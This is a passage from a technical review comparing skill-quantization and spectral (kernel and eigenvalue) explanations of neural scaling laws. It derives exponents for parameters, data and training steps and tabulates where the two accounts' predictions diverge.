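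The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. The loss on each subtask, however, stayed on a plateau and then dropped, generally at smaller scales for more common subtasks. The curves were noisier when network size varied than when the amount of data did, possibly because a network's random starting weights affect which subtasks it learns.

The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. Michaud and colleagues attributed this to learning times, which grew as p_k^−0.81 instead of p_k^−1, so the network learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. However, using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. The finite number of subtasks must also contribute. Once the network has learned 100 of the 500 subtasks, the combined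 frequency of the rest, relative to the learned ones, is only about half what it would be if the list were endless. The loss therefore falls faster than the formula predicts, as it did when Hutter's learner ran out of words.

The data exponent was also higher than predicted when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspected that measuring at the lowest average loss missed subtasks that the network learned later in the same run. When they included those subtasks, the number learned grew approximately as D^(1/(1+α)), as predicted. The parameter exponent was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. They suggested that a larger network may be easier to train, as well as having room for more subtasks.

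The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce a smooth average from sudden gains. It can't show that language works this way, because the researchers built discrete subtasks and power-law frequencies into the data. It did test the second hypothesis, that a network trained on hundreds of problems at once learns them roughly in order of frequency, and the results supported it.

### An exact solution

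Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out mathematically how learning proceeds on the same task. For each subtask k they defined a function g_k. If an input belongs to subtask k, g_k is +1 or −1 depending on the parity, and otherwise it is 0. No two of these functions are ever nonzero on the same input. The model's output is a weighted sum,

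f = Σ a_k·b_k·g_k

where a_k and b_k are adjustable parameters. The product r_k = a_k·b_k is the strength of skill k. It starts near 0, and in suitable units the correct value is 1. The error is a squared difference, so the loss on subtask k is (1 − r_k)²/2.

The parity functions are already built into this model, so it only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The product of two parameters imitates a network with two layers. If gradient descent starts with a_k and b_k equal, the strength grows at the rate

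dr_k/dt = 2η·p_k·r_k·(1 − r_k)

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve, which also describes the spread of an infection through a population. Growth is slow at first because the gradient for a_k is proportional to b_k, and the gradient for b_k is proportional to a_k, so when both are tiny neither can change quickly. As they grow, they speed each other up. With only one parameter per skill, there would be no initial plateau, and each skill would improve fastest at the start.

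A skill's strength depends on time only through the product p_k·t, so a skill half as common follows the same curve at half the speed. The time to learn a skill is therefore proportional to 1/p_k, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed.

The scaling law in time follows from this. Multiplying the training time by 2^(1+α) brings the skill at rank 2k exactly as far along as the skill at rank k was before. The skills around rank 2k have 2^−α times the combined frequency of those around rank k, so the excess loss is 2^−α times what it was. Excess loss is therefore proportional to training time raised to the power −α/(1+α).

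The exponent would be the same if skills improved gradually from the first step instead of following an S-shaped curve, provided that their progress depended only on p_k·t.

The skills also don't have to arrive one after another. Nam and colleagues describe "stage-like" training, in which the network finishes learning one skill before the next emerges. Their formulas allow this for the most common skills, but less common skills have almost the same frequency as their neighbours in the ranking. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill could grow from 5 to 95 per cent of its full strength before the eleventh reached 5 per cent only if both started below about 10^−19 of full strength. In any realistic network, many skills would be partly learned at the same time.

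For data and parameters, the exact model reproduces the exponents of Michaud and colleagues. Nam and colleagues also derived an exponent for compute, which they defined as the number of parameters multiplied by training time. The excess loss is approximately a term proportional to t^(−α/(1+α)) plus a term proportional to N^−α. A fixed amount of compute is best used by balancing the two terms, so training time should grow as N^(1+α). Compute then grows as N^(2+α), and the excess loss falls with compute with an exponent of α/(2+α). The table shows the results for α = 0.4.

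| Resource increased tenfold | Exponent | Value | Excess loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 0.40 | 40% |
| Data | α/(1+α) | 0.29 | 52% |
| Training steps | α/(1+α) | 0.29 | 52% |
| Compute, optimally divided | α/(2+α) | 0.17 | 68% |

The first three rows assume that nothing else is in short supply. A network with ten times the parameters needs about 25 times as many steps to make full use of them. The exponents also assume an infinite number of skills, and when α is small, even a very long list is too short for them to be accurate. In a simulation with 50,000 skills and α = 0.1, the loss fell noticeably faster than the simple formula predicts.

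### Predicting real networks from one skill

A real network has no parity functions built in and has to learn which bits are relevant. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by adding a constant for each resource, and they set the constants by training a network on a single subtask. The network learned 22 times more slowly than the idealised model, and it needed about 800 examples of the subtask and about four hidden neurons.

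They then used these constants, without further fitting, to predict the results for a task with five subtasks, α = 0.6 and parities of 3 bits out of 32. The most common subtask makes up 59 per cent of the examples, so a network should learn it from a training set of about 1,350 examples. The least common makes up 4.5 per cent and should need about 17,700. The predicted curves for time, data and network width were close to those of the trained networks.

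The networks differed from the model in some consistent ways. Once a network began to learn a subtask, it took longer to finish than predicted, because several neurons together compute a parity, each with its own S-shaped curve, and the slowest ones delay completion. As the amount of data increased, networks learned a subtask more abruptly than the model predicts. In the model, half the necessary examples give 29 per cent of the full strength. Nam and colleagues suggested that a network may treat a few examples of a rare subtask as noise in the common ones. Results for network width varied a lot between runs, because some networks used their neurons for a rarer subtask while a more common one remained unlearned.

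They also trained a transformer on five subtasks with α = 0.9. Each skill appeared at a time proportional to k^(1+α), as predicted, so the pattern isn't limited to two-layer networks.

Predicting the other four skills from the first is much stronger evidence than fitting a power law to an average. But the test covered only five skills, with a 13-fold range of frequencies in the main experiment, and no input required more than one skill. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent complicated interactions between skills, which are surely common in language.

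### Which assumptions matter?

The quantization model assumes that every quantum needs the same capacity. This is clearly unrealistic, since adding long numbers presumably takes more of a network than recalling the capital of France. If the capacity a quantum needs is unrelated to its rank, only the average capacity matters and the exponent is still α. If rarer quanta tend to be larger, with capacity growing as k^γ, then n quanta need a number of parameters proportional to n^(1+γ), and the exponent falls to α/(1+γ). With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, it would be 0.27. Researchers therefore can't infer the frequencies of the quanta from a measured exponent in N unless they also know how the sizes of the quanta vary with rank.

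Michaud and colleagues examined the assumption that every quantum reduces the loss equally each time it is used. The power law is exact if learning each quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by the same factor, because the loss then falls by the same number of nats each time. They also considered a case in which the loss on a token starts at −log p_k, as if the model predicted the token from its frequency alone, and falls to zero when the model learns the relevant quantum. Rare quanta then reduce the loss more per use, and the excess loss gains a term proportional to n^−α·log n.

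The result is approximately a power law, but its exponent differs noticeably from α. With α = 0.4, the local exponent is about 0.30 after a thousand quanta and still only 0.34 after a million. A curve like this could look straight over several orders of magnitude and lead a researcher to estimate the wrong α.

The loss can follow a power law even if networks do not learn quanta in strict order of frequency. At a given scale, luck may leave a network with some of the rarer quanta and without some of the more common ones. If the chance of having learned quantum k depends only on k/n, where n now measures how far down the list the network has reached, the excess loss still falls as n^−α. The main requirement is that networks rarely miss very common quanta. The disorder that both groups saw in their experiments on network size is therefore compatible with a smooth power law.

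The assumption that quanta are independent is a more serious problem. In the theory, a quantum's frequency determines when the network learns it. If the network must learn a rarer quantum before a common one, the common one's frequency no longer predicts when it is learned. Michaud and colleagues accept that quanta may form a hierarchy of dependencies.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's separate features with hierarchical data. In its basic model, each label expands into a few symbols, each of which expands into simpler symbols, and so on down to the input. The learner must infer the expansion rules from correlations in the data. Noise hides these correlations until the number of examples reaches about v·m^L, where v is the number of symbols, m is the number of ways to expand each one, and L is the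 number of levels.

With 10 symbols, 5 expansions each and 3 levels, the threshold is about 1,250 examples, and a fourth level raises it to 6,250. Experiments with deep convolutional networks confirmed that the learning curve is S-shaped around this point. So when all the rules are equally common and depend on one another, the learner acquires them at about the same time, and the average loss falls steeply near the threshold instead of following a power law.

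The theory also treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks. If the network has room for 1,000 quanta but the data supports only 500, the network learns 500, and making it larger changes nothing. In practice, as Michaud and colleagues point out, larger networks learn more from the same data, so extra parameters can make up for some missing data. Extra parameters also always lower the loss in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which adds separate terms for parameters and data. The strict bottleneck keeps only the larger term. That term is at least half of the sum, so the two versions of the excess loss never differ by more than a factor of two. The difference would be hard to see on a log-log plot, but it would matter when deciding how to divide a budget between parameters and data.

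Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete. They noted that gradual improvement seems typical of language models, and that predictions of most single tokens improve at several scales. They can explain such a token as polygenic, meaning that predicting it depends on several quanta that the network learns at different scales. But they acknowledged that treating scaling as smooth might be simpler than assuming that most tokens depend on many hidden steps. They also acknowledged that larger networks may learn different things from smaller ones, rather than the same quanta plus additional ones.

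Enough small steps can add up to almost any gradual curve, so smooth improvement in predicting a token is not by itself evidence against the theory.

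## How can the spectrum of the data produce the same curve?

In the spectral account, the same power laws arise without sudden gains, because a network can learn each eigenmode gradually. The simplest case is linear regression, in which the model multiplies each input number by an adjustable coefficient and adds the results.

### From eigenvalues to exponents

Any input can be rewritten in terms of its eigenmodes, just as the brightness of two neighbouring pixels can be rewritten as a sum and a difference. Let x_k be the amount of mode k in an input, measured from its average. The modes are uncorrelated, and mode k has variance λ_k, proportional to k^−(1+α). The value to predict is a weighted sum of the modes, Σ w_k·x_k, and the model's prediction is Σ v_k·x_k. Since the modes are uncorrelated, the average squared error splits into one term per mode:

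loss = Σ λ_k·(w_k − v_k)²

Suppose the target weights all modes equally, so w_k = 1 for every k. A strong mode still matters more than a weak one because it varies more, and ignoring mode k adds λ_k to the loss. If the model has the right coefficients for the first n modes and zero for the rest, its loss is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which is proportional to n^−α.

This is the same sum that Michaud and colleagues used for unlearned quanta, with eigenvalues in place of frequencies. If a model with N parameters can learn roughly N modes, the loss falls as N^−α. *Effective Frontiers* also allows for networks that use their parameters less efficiently. This inefficiency lowers the exponent in the same way that rare quanta do when they need extra capacity.

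For training steps, suppose that the model starts with every v_k at zero and learns by gradient descent in very small steps. In suitable units, each coefficient changes at the rate

dv_k/dt = λ_k·(w_k − v_k)

The gap between v_k and w_k therefore shrinks as exp(−λ_k·t), and the squared error on mode k shrinks as exp(−2λ_k·t). The table shows how much of that error remains when α = 0.4 and the strongest mode has an eigenvalue of 1.

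| Mode | Eigenvalue | Left at t = 100 | Left at t = 1,000 | Left at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 73% | 4% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.000063 | 99% | 88% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.0000025 | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| All modes together | | 16% | 8.3% | 4.3% |

By time t, the model has mostly learned the modes for which λ_k·t is well above 1 and has barely begun to learn those for which it is well below 1. The boundary is at a rank proportional to t^(1/(1+α)), and the eigenvalues of the modes beyond it add up to an amount proportional to t^(−α/(1+α)). This is the same exponent as for quanta, and the values in the bottom row of the table fall at about that rate.

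The boundary is wide. At any moment, the modes between 5 and 95 per cent learned, measured by squared error, span an 18-fold range of ranks. This width does not affect the exponent, because the boundary keeps the same shape on a logarithmic scale as it moves down the list.

The two accounts agree because λ_k, like a quantum's frequency, sets both how fast the model learns an item and how much the loss falls once the model has learned it. If the target weights the modes unequally, λ_k still sets the learning speed, but the fall in loss also depends on the target's weights. Let the contribution of mode k to the loss, λ_k·w_k², be proportional to k^−(1+β), while λ_k is still proportional to k^−(1+α). The number of modes learned still depends on α, but the loss from the unlearned modes depends on β. The exponent is then β for parameters and β/(1+α) for training steps. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2,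 these are 0.2 and 0.14, about half their values for an equally weighted target. To predict the exponent, a forecaster therefore needs to know both the spectrum and how the target is spread over the modes.

### Kernels and neural networks

Linear regression on pixels can only learn weighted sums of pixels. Kernel regression, which predicts from similarity to the training inputs, removes this limit if its kernel K(x, x′) is more complicated than the pixel-by-pixel product. Any suitable kernel can be written as

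K(x, x′) = Σ λ_k·φ_k(x)·φ_k(x′)

The kernel's eigenmodes φ_k are fixed functions of the input, possibly complicated ones. They are uncorrelated over the data, and each is scaled so that its average square is 1. Kernel regression is equivalent to linear regression on the quantities √λ_k·φ_k(x), so the derivation above still applies.

For a neural network, the kernel follows from the way it trains. Suppose that the network's output on input x is f(x) and that it takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce its error on a training input x′. Each parameter θ_i moves by an amount proportional to ∂f(x′)/∂θ_i, the sensitivity of the output on x′ to that parameter. This movement changes the output on x in proportion to ∂f(x)/∂θ_i. Adding up over all parameters, the effect of training on x′ on the prediction for x is proportional to

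K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θ_i · ∂f(x′)/∂θ_i

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. In a linear model of photographs, the output's sensitivity to each coefficient is the brightness of the corresponding pixel, so the formula reduces to the pixel-by-pixel product described earlier.

In most networks the sensitivities depend on the current parameters, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot and his co-authors showed that if the hidden layers are infinitely wide and the starting weights have the right scale, the kernel depends only on the architecture and stays fixed throughout training. Training such a network with squared error until it fits its data gives the same predictions as kernel regression. The kernel of a finite network at a given moment is called its empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK).

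### Learning curves for a fixed kernel

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated how the average error of kernel regression on each mode changes as the number of training examples grows. They derived the same formula from two approximations, one that follows the effect of adding a single example and another from statistical physics. An extra example always removes a larger percentage of the error on a mode with a large eigenvalue than on one with a small eigenvalue.

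For a power-law spectrum and an equally weighted target, their formula gives two possible exponents for data, depending on the ridge, a penalty on large coefficients. With no ridge, the model fits its training data exactly. D examples give D equations, enough to determine roughly D coefficients, so the loss falls as D^−α. With a fixed ridge, the model learns a mode only once D·λ_k is large enough to outweigh the penalty. The number of modes learned then grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), which is the same exponent for data as in the skill account.

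A small ridge penalty has little effect until the dataset is large. The curve starts with the steeper exponent and changes to the shallower one at around D = ridge^(−1/α), so the researcher's choice of penalty can cause a break. With a ridge of 0.1 and α = 0.4, the change comes at roughly 300 examples.

A smooth curve also depends on how the eigenvalues are spread. Bordelon and colleagues studied inputs distributed evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where the modes are waves of varying fineness across the surface. All waves of the same fineness, or degree, have the same eigenvalue, and in high dimensions there are about d^k/k! waves of degree k. Because these modes are equally strong, learning which of them the target uses takes about as many examples as there are modes of that degree. The error therefore falls in stages, one degree at a time.

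Such stages appear in experiments. For a standard kernel on random 20-dimensional inputs, the error dropped sharply near 20 and again near 210 examples, which are the numbers of modes in the first two groups. A larger ridge penalty smoothed out these drops. In the skill account, equally common skills likewise produce a steep fall instead of a power law. To produce a power law, both accounts need a ranked list of modes or skills without large groups of ties.

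The predictions also matched trained networks. Bordelon and colleagues tested two-layer networks with 10,000 hidden units and four-layer networks with 500 units per layer. In the four-layer networks, the error on a target made of degree-2 waves fell only with more than 200 examples, and the networks did not learn a degree-4 target at any dataset size tested. On 8,000 images of handwritten digits, the theory predicted the total error of both kernel regression and a trained network. These conditions favoured the theory because the networks were wide and the datasets small, so the kernel should have changed little during training.

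### The dimension of the data

So far the power-law spectrum is an assumption, but it may come from the geometry of the data. Photographs of a single object from every angle each contain thousands of pixels, but they vary in only a few ways, such as rotation and lighting. They lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with few dimensions inside the much larger space of possible images.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived an exponent from d, the number of dimensions of the data manifold. Their argument can be illustrated with a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, divided into small cubes with sides of length s. There are s^−d small cubes. If the model uses one set of parameters for each, its total number of parameters, N, is proportional to s^−d. If the model fits a flat, sloping surface within each small cube and the target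 is smooth, its error there is proportional to s², and its squared error to s⁴. Substituting N for s^−d gives a loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

Networks with rectified linear units, a common component that outputs zero for negative inputs, compute functions made of linear pieces. The argument also applies to the loss of a language model. Near the correct probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is proportional to the square of the error, so the excess loss has the same exponent as the squared error.

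With d = 10, the exponent is 0.4. Halving the side of the small cubes takes 2^10 (1,024) times as many parameters and reduces the loss to one sixteenth. If d is large, even a modest gain in resolution takes many orders of magnitude more parameters. Sharma and Kaplan argued that this is why scaling laws hold over such long ranges.

Testing the formula required a separate measurement of d, which came from comparing the distances from each data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In one dimension, the second distance is more than twice the first for half of the points, but in ten dimensions for only about one point in 1,000. The measurement used the activity of a network's last hidden layer. When networks learned to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, the measured dimension was close to 4/α, as predicted.

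The result for language was much less precise. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. They noted that 4/d is only a minimum for α, because a target with a simple structure can be easier to learn than a general smooth function. For example, if the data combines several independent factors whose losses add up, the network can learn each separately, and the exponent depends on the dimension of the largest factor instead of the total dimension. Three factors of 10 dimensions each would give an exponent of 4/10 instead of 4/30.

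The real mismatch is probably larger, because the theory concerns the excess loss, whereas 0.076 comes from a fit with no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34, which applies to the excess loss, corresponds to a dimension of only 12. The measured dimension of 90 or more is still compatible with the inequality, but a minimum exponent of 0.04 does little to explain a measured 0.34.

### How smoothness sets the spectrum

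Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, connected the manifold argument to kernels. If a kernel on a d-dimensional manifold has t continuous derivatives, its eigenvalues fall at least as fast as k^−(1+t/d). For a typical kernel of that smoothness they fall no faster, so α is about t/d.

Waves on a closed loop, or on its higher-dimensional equivalent, show why dimension matters. A smooth kernel gives fine waves small eigenvalues. The number of waves coarser than a given fineness grows in proportion to that fineness in one dimension, but as its d-th power in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, a learner must therefore go through about 1,000 times as many waves to reach ones twice as fine, so the eigenvalues fall slowly with rank. High-dimensional data therefore has a small α.

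Bahri and colleagues also distinguished two easily confused kinds of scaling. In resolution-limited scaling, the scarce resource determines how many modes the model can learn. The exponent is α both for parameters when data is plentiful and for data when parameters are plentiful and the model trains until it fits the data. In variance-limited scaling, the resource that grows is already plentiful. For example, as a small network trains on more data, its loss approaches the best that a network of its size can achieve, and the remaining gap falls as 1/D for any dataset. The exponent is 1 because the gap comes from random differences between training samples, whose variance is proportional to 1/D.

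They measured exponents close to 1 in the variance-limited cases across various architectures, datasets and losses. An experimenter who subtracts the plateau of a small model and fits the rest would therefore get an exponent that contains no information about the spectrum. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that, in a linear model, the resource in shortest supply always has the resolution-limited exponent and the others have the variance-limited one, so the two regimes are not separate phases of learning.

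In the resolution-limited cases, Bahri and colleagues compared the exponents for random networks' features on small images of digits with the spectra of the corresponding kernels, and the exponents were close to α, as predicted. They also found that merging the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader categories had no visible effect on the exponent for data, while adding noise to the images of CIFAR-10 had a large effect. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs, as it would if the spectrum of the images determined it. However, the relation between exponent and dimension was much less clear for standard image datasets than for artificial ones.

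### A joint law for parameters and data

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) first examined the spectra of real data, using the 3,072 colour values in each CIFAR-10 image and a 768-number representation of Wikipedia text. In both cases, the eigenvalues followed a power law from about rank 10 for a few orders of magnitude, then fell steeply near the last rank.

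The pixels' spectrum is too short for the derivation. Linear regression on 3,072 numbers has at most 3,072 modes to learn, so it could not keep improving as a power law on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Maloney and colleagues found that a random nonlinear layer, which computes many random weighted sums of the pixels and sets the negative results to zero, solves this. The new features had a longer power-law spectrum than the pixels, and it grew longer as they added features, up to a limit set by the number of images. A linear layer of the same size added no modes, because a weighted sum of its outputs is still a weighted sum of the pixels.

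They then built a model with these properties. It generates data from a very long list of hidden modes with eigenvalues proportional to k^−(1+α), and the correct answer depends on all of them. The learner sees only N random mixtures of the modes and fits a coefficient to each, using D examples and the best possible ridge. In this report's notation, the loss follows

L = L0·(1/N + 1/D)^α

where L0 is a constant. When data is plentiful, the law reduces to N^−α, and when parameters are plentiful, to D^−α. Both of Bahri and colleagues' regimes are in the formula. If D is much larger than N, the loss exceeds its plateau by approximately L0·α·N^(1−α)/D, which falls with an exponent of 1.

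With α = 0.4 and equal numbers of parameters and examples, multiplying the parameters alone by ten reduces the loss to 79 per cent of its original value, and even unlimited parameters would reduce it only to 76 per cent. Multiplying both by ten reduces it to 40 per cent. For a fixed product of N and D, the loss is lowest when they are equal, so the two should grow together, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for language models. This agreement only partly supports the theory. Maloney and colleagues calculated the best possible fit without simulating training, so their model gives no scaling law for training steps or compute. The power law also requires more hidden modes than parameters or examples, and it breaks down when either exceeds the number of modes.

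### One pass through the data

Large language models usually see most of their training text once or a few times, so they don't fit it exactly. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*. Their learner also fits coefficients to N random mixtures of infinitely many modes, but it takes a single gradient descent step on each example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples.

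They wanted to resolve a conflict with classical statistics. A model with more parameters can fit the noise in its training data more closely, which adds a variance error that grows with the size of the model. Yet the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has no such term, and larger models always do better in it. For an equally weighted target, Lin and colleagues proved that the excess loss is, up to constant factors and a logarithm of D,

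N^−α + D^(−α/(1+α))

This formula has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law. Earlier calculations mostly let one resource become infinite and used approximations from physics. Lin and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the error that hold for any finite number of parameters and examples.

The variance error is still present but small, at about min(N, D^(1/(1+α)))/D, where the numerator is the number of modes the learner has had time to fit. With α = 0.4, a million parameters and a million examples, the learner has fit only around 19,000 modes, ignoring constants. The remaining parameters have barely moved from zero and can't fit much noise. Lin and colleagues describe the variance as smaller in order than the other terms, but by their formula it falls at the same rate as the data term when the model is very large and the initial step size is constant, which still leaves the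 exponents unchanged.

In simulations with α = 0.5, the researchers fitted exponents of 0.54 for parameters and 0.34 for data, compared with predictions of 0.50 and 0.33. With α = 1, they fitted 1.07 and 0.49, compared with predictions of 1 and 0.5. The theory therefore works well in the setting it describes, where the inputs are normally distributed and the researchers chose the spectrum.

They also derived how to divide compute, taken as N·D, between parameters and data. The result matches the one Nam and colleagues obtained from discrete skills, except that the number of examples replaces training time. With α = 0.4, ten times the compute should go into 2.6 times the parameters and 3.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended scaling each by a factor of about 3.2, and the theory approaches that split as α approaches zero.

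The noise matters more for an easy target, where β is larger than α and the strongest modes account for most of the answer. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.8, the exponent for data would be β/(1+α), or 0.57, without label noise. With noise and a constant initial step size, the variance dominates and the exponent falls to 0.29. Reducing the step size as the dataset grows raises it to β/(1+β), or 0.44. The choice of step size can thus change the measured exponent even when the spectrum and the target stay the same.

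The next table lists the exponents for an equally weighted target, with the value for α = 0.4 in brackets.

| Theory | Parameters | Examples | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and colleagues | – | α (0.40) | No ridge |
| Bordelon and colleagues | – | α/(1+α) (0.29) | Fixed ridge |
| Bahri and colleagues | α (0.40) | α (0.40) | Exact fit, other resource plentiful |
| Maloney and colleagues | α (0.40) | α (0.40) | Best ridge, no label noise |
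| Lin and colleagues | α (0.40) | α/(1+α) (0.29) | Each example used once |

The theories agree on parameters but differ on data, because a learner that uses each example once, or has a fixed ridge, stops before it has extracted everything the examples contain. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) extended the one-pass analysis of Lin and colleagues to repeated passes and found that when data is scarce, reusing it can lower the loss further. Converting an observed exponent for data into α therefore requires knowing how the model was trained. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), which concerns training on a mixture of sources, still draws on the one-pass law and its power-law spectrum.

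### Networks that learn their features

All these kernel theories keep the learner's features fixed. A random-feature model only learns how to combine features drawn at random before training, and the NTK of an infinitely wide network doesn't change during training. In real networks, the internal representations change during training, and so do the eigenmodes and eigenvalues. The spectrum at the start of training may therefore not determine what they learn later or how quickly.

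In the parity experiments of Nam and colleagues, a network needed about 800 examples to learn the parity of 3 particular bits out of 32. There are 4,960 such three-bit parities. The fixed kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network treats all input bits alike, so all 4,960 parities have the same eigenvalue. By the argument that explains the stages on a sphere, a learner with this kernel would need several thousand examples to find the right one. The network presumably needed fewer because it learned which bits were relevant and adapted its features to them.

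Bahri and colleagues also found that features from trained networks scale noticeably better than random ones. A theory that uses random features would therefore predict too small an exponent for trained networks.

Maloney and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection. Their model has fixed features and still reproduces the power laws and plateaus of language models, so they concluded that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws. Their model is a persuasive explanation of why power laws occur, but it does not show that feature learning leaves the exponents unchanged, and practical forecasts depend on them.

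A small change to the linear model shows how feature learning can affect them. As in the model of Nam and colleagues, replace each coefficient v_k with a product of two adjustable numbers, a_k·b_k, which start out equal and close to zero. The eNTK's eigenvalue for mode k is now λ_k·(a_k² + b_k²), which grows as the network learns the mode. The coefficient follows

dv_k/dt = 2λ_k·v_k·(w_k − v_k)

With fixed features, the time to learn a mode was proportional to 1/λ_k. It is now proportional to 1/(λ_k·w_k), apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting values, so the network learns modes that have a large weight in the target faster than before.

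If the target gives all modes equal weight, feature learning leaves the exponent for training steps at α/(1+α). If the weights increase with rank, so that β is smaller than α, feature learning raises the exponent from β/(1+α) to β/(1 + (α+β)/2). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the exponent rises from 0.10 to 0.125, and ten times the training leaves 75 per cent of the loss instead of 79. If the weights decrease with rank, feature learning lowers the exponent, because the network starts with almost no sensitivity to any mode and is slow to become sensitive to those with small weights. The effect of feature learning on the exponent therefore depends on both the target and the starting point.

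This example is much simpler than a real network because training changes only the eigenvalues of its modes. A deep network can also combine old features into new ones, as it must to learn a parity, and this changes the modes themselves.

The spectral description can accommodate such changes by using the eNTK at each moment in place of a fixed kernel. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, start from an exact identity. For a very small step of gradient descent, the fall in the loss is proportional to

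Σ λ_k·g_k²

where λ_k is now an eigenvalue of the current eNTK and g_k is the part of the loss's gradient, taken with respect to the network's outputs, that lies along mode k. The identity holds for any differentiable network and loss, including the loss of a language model. Using it, they found that training moves towards weaker modes and that feature learning helps it to continue there.

However, the identity describes one step at a time, so it doesn't predict a scaling law. To derive an exponent, a theory also has to specify how λ_k and g_k change throughout training. This is easy with a fixed kernel because each eigenvalue stays the same and each error shrinks exponentially. With feature learning, the eigenvalues depend on what the network has already learned, so a spectrum measured before training is not enough to calculate them.

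## Where do the two accounts predict different things?

If the data is encoded suitably, skill frequencies are eigenvalues, and the skill account is a special case of the spectral one. Both then predict the same curves for loss against number of parameters and training steps. The accounts differ on what a single example contains, so they make different predictions about repeated data, individual examples and variation between training runs.

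### Skill frequencies as eigenvalues

Suppose that every example belongs to exactly one skill and is represented by a list of numbers x_1, x_2, and so on, where x_k is 1 if the example belongs to skill k and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalues of the data's second-moment matrix are then the skill frequencies. The entry in row j and column k of this matrix is the average of x_j·x_k over all examples. The entries off the diagonal are zero because no example belongs to two skills, and the k-th diagonal entry is p_k, the share of examples that belong to skill k. The eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal entries, so if three skills make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the data, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

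This matrix measures variation from zero instead of from the average. The two are the same for the parity functions g_k that Nam, Fonseca and colleagues used in their exact solution. Each g_k is +1 and −1 equally often on its own skill and 0 on all others, so its average is zero and its variance is exactly p_k. The corresponding kernel, the sum of g_k(x)·g_k(x′) over all skills, is 1 for two examples of the same skill with the same answer and −1 if their answers differ. It is 0 for examples of different skills, so a learner with this kernel transfers nothing from one skill to another.

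Linear regression on these functions has the loss Σ p_k·(w_k − v_k)², and gradient descent corrects coefficient k at a rate proportional to p_k. These are the equations of the spectral account with p_k in place of λ_k. Both accounts therefore predict that the excess loss falls with an exponent of α in parameters and α/(1+α) in training steps, so we can't tell from either curve which account is right.

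### Where the predictions part

The next table compares two extreme cases. In one, each example depends on a single skill. In the other, each example contains some amount of every mode.

| Observation | One skill per example | Every mode in every example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for repeated passes over D examples | α/(1+α) | α, for Gaussian-like data with little or no ridge |
| Loss on one example as scale grows | Flat, then a single drop | Many small changes, some of them upwards |
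| Examples that one component affects | A share p_k | Nearly all |
| Showing some examples more often | Networks learn their skill sooner | The strengths and directions of many modes change |
| Different random seeds | Near the threshold, some runs have the skill and others lack it | All runs have learned the mode to a similar degree |

The spectral entries for reweighting and random seeds are deductions from the linear model, not experimental results.

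**Repeated data.** The second-moment matrix is an average over all possible data, but a learner that trains repeatedly on D examples has only those examples. If each example belongs to one skill, the training set contains no information about skills missing from it, and many examples repeat common skills. With α = 0.4, a random set of 1,000 examples contains about 190 different skills, and a million examples contain about 27,000. The number of different skills grows as D^(1/(1+α)), which leads to the exponent of α/(1+α).

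If every mode instead varies independently with a normal distribution, each example carries information about all the coefficients, so the loss falls as D^−α when there is no ridge. Maloney and colleagues recommend scaling parameters and data equally because, they explain, each extra example lets the model learn about one more hidden feature, which it needs one more parameter to represent.

Both datasets can have the same spectrum, so the spectrum alone doesn't determine the exponent for data. An exponent of α would be hard to explain with separate skills, even if each example used several. If each used ten, D examples would contain about 10·D uses of skills, which shifts the curve without changing its slope. An exponent of α/(1+α) would do little to confirm the skill account, because the spectral account also gives that exponent with a fixed ridge or a single pass.

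**Single examples.** In the Gaussian model, the error on one example is the sum of its unlearned modes, some of which cancel, so learning one can make the prediction worse. With α = 0.4, going from 100 learned modes to 1,000 cuts the average squared error by 60 per cent, but about a third of the examples get worse. If larger scale only adds skills, an example that depends on one skill can't get worse. This isn't a clean test for language, because a better model may correctly give a low probability to a token that happens to occur.

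The two accounts differ in how many examples a deletion would affect. With α = 0.4, the 100th most common skill matters for about one example in 2,000. If an experimenter could delete it from a network, the loss would rise by the full amount on those examples and stay the same on the rest. Deleting a mode with the same eigenvalue would raise the average loss by the same amount, but the increase would be spread over nearly all examples.

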